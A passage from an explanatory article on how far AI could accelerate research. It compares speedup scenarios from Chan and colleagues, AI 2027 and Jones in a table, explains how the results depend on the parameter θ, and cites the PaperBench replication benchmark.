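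| Chan and colleagues: a year of AI progress in four weeks | 13 | 58% | 83% |
| *AI 2027*: AI software improves 50 times as fast | 50 | 79% | Impossible |
| Jones: productivity growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% | 1.4 | None | None |

The two rows about AI research are the least reliable, because AI companies spend much more than a third of their research money on chips. The multiples also leave out time spent waiting for cells or patients. The results change a good deal with θ. In the third column, a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about 30% of human tasks if θ is −0.5, but 73% if it is −3.

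Nobody has measured these shares across whole fields. Jones suggests listing the tasks involved in real research and testing AI on each one. A 2025 benchmark called PaperBench did something similar, dividing the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded parts. The best AI system at the time scored 21%. Today's systems would probably do much better, but the benchmark covered only replication, so no system had to decide what was worth studying.
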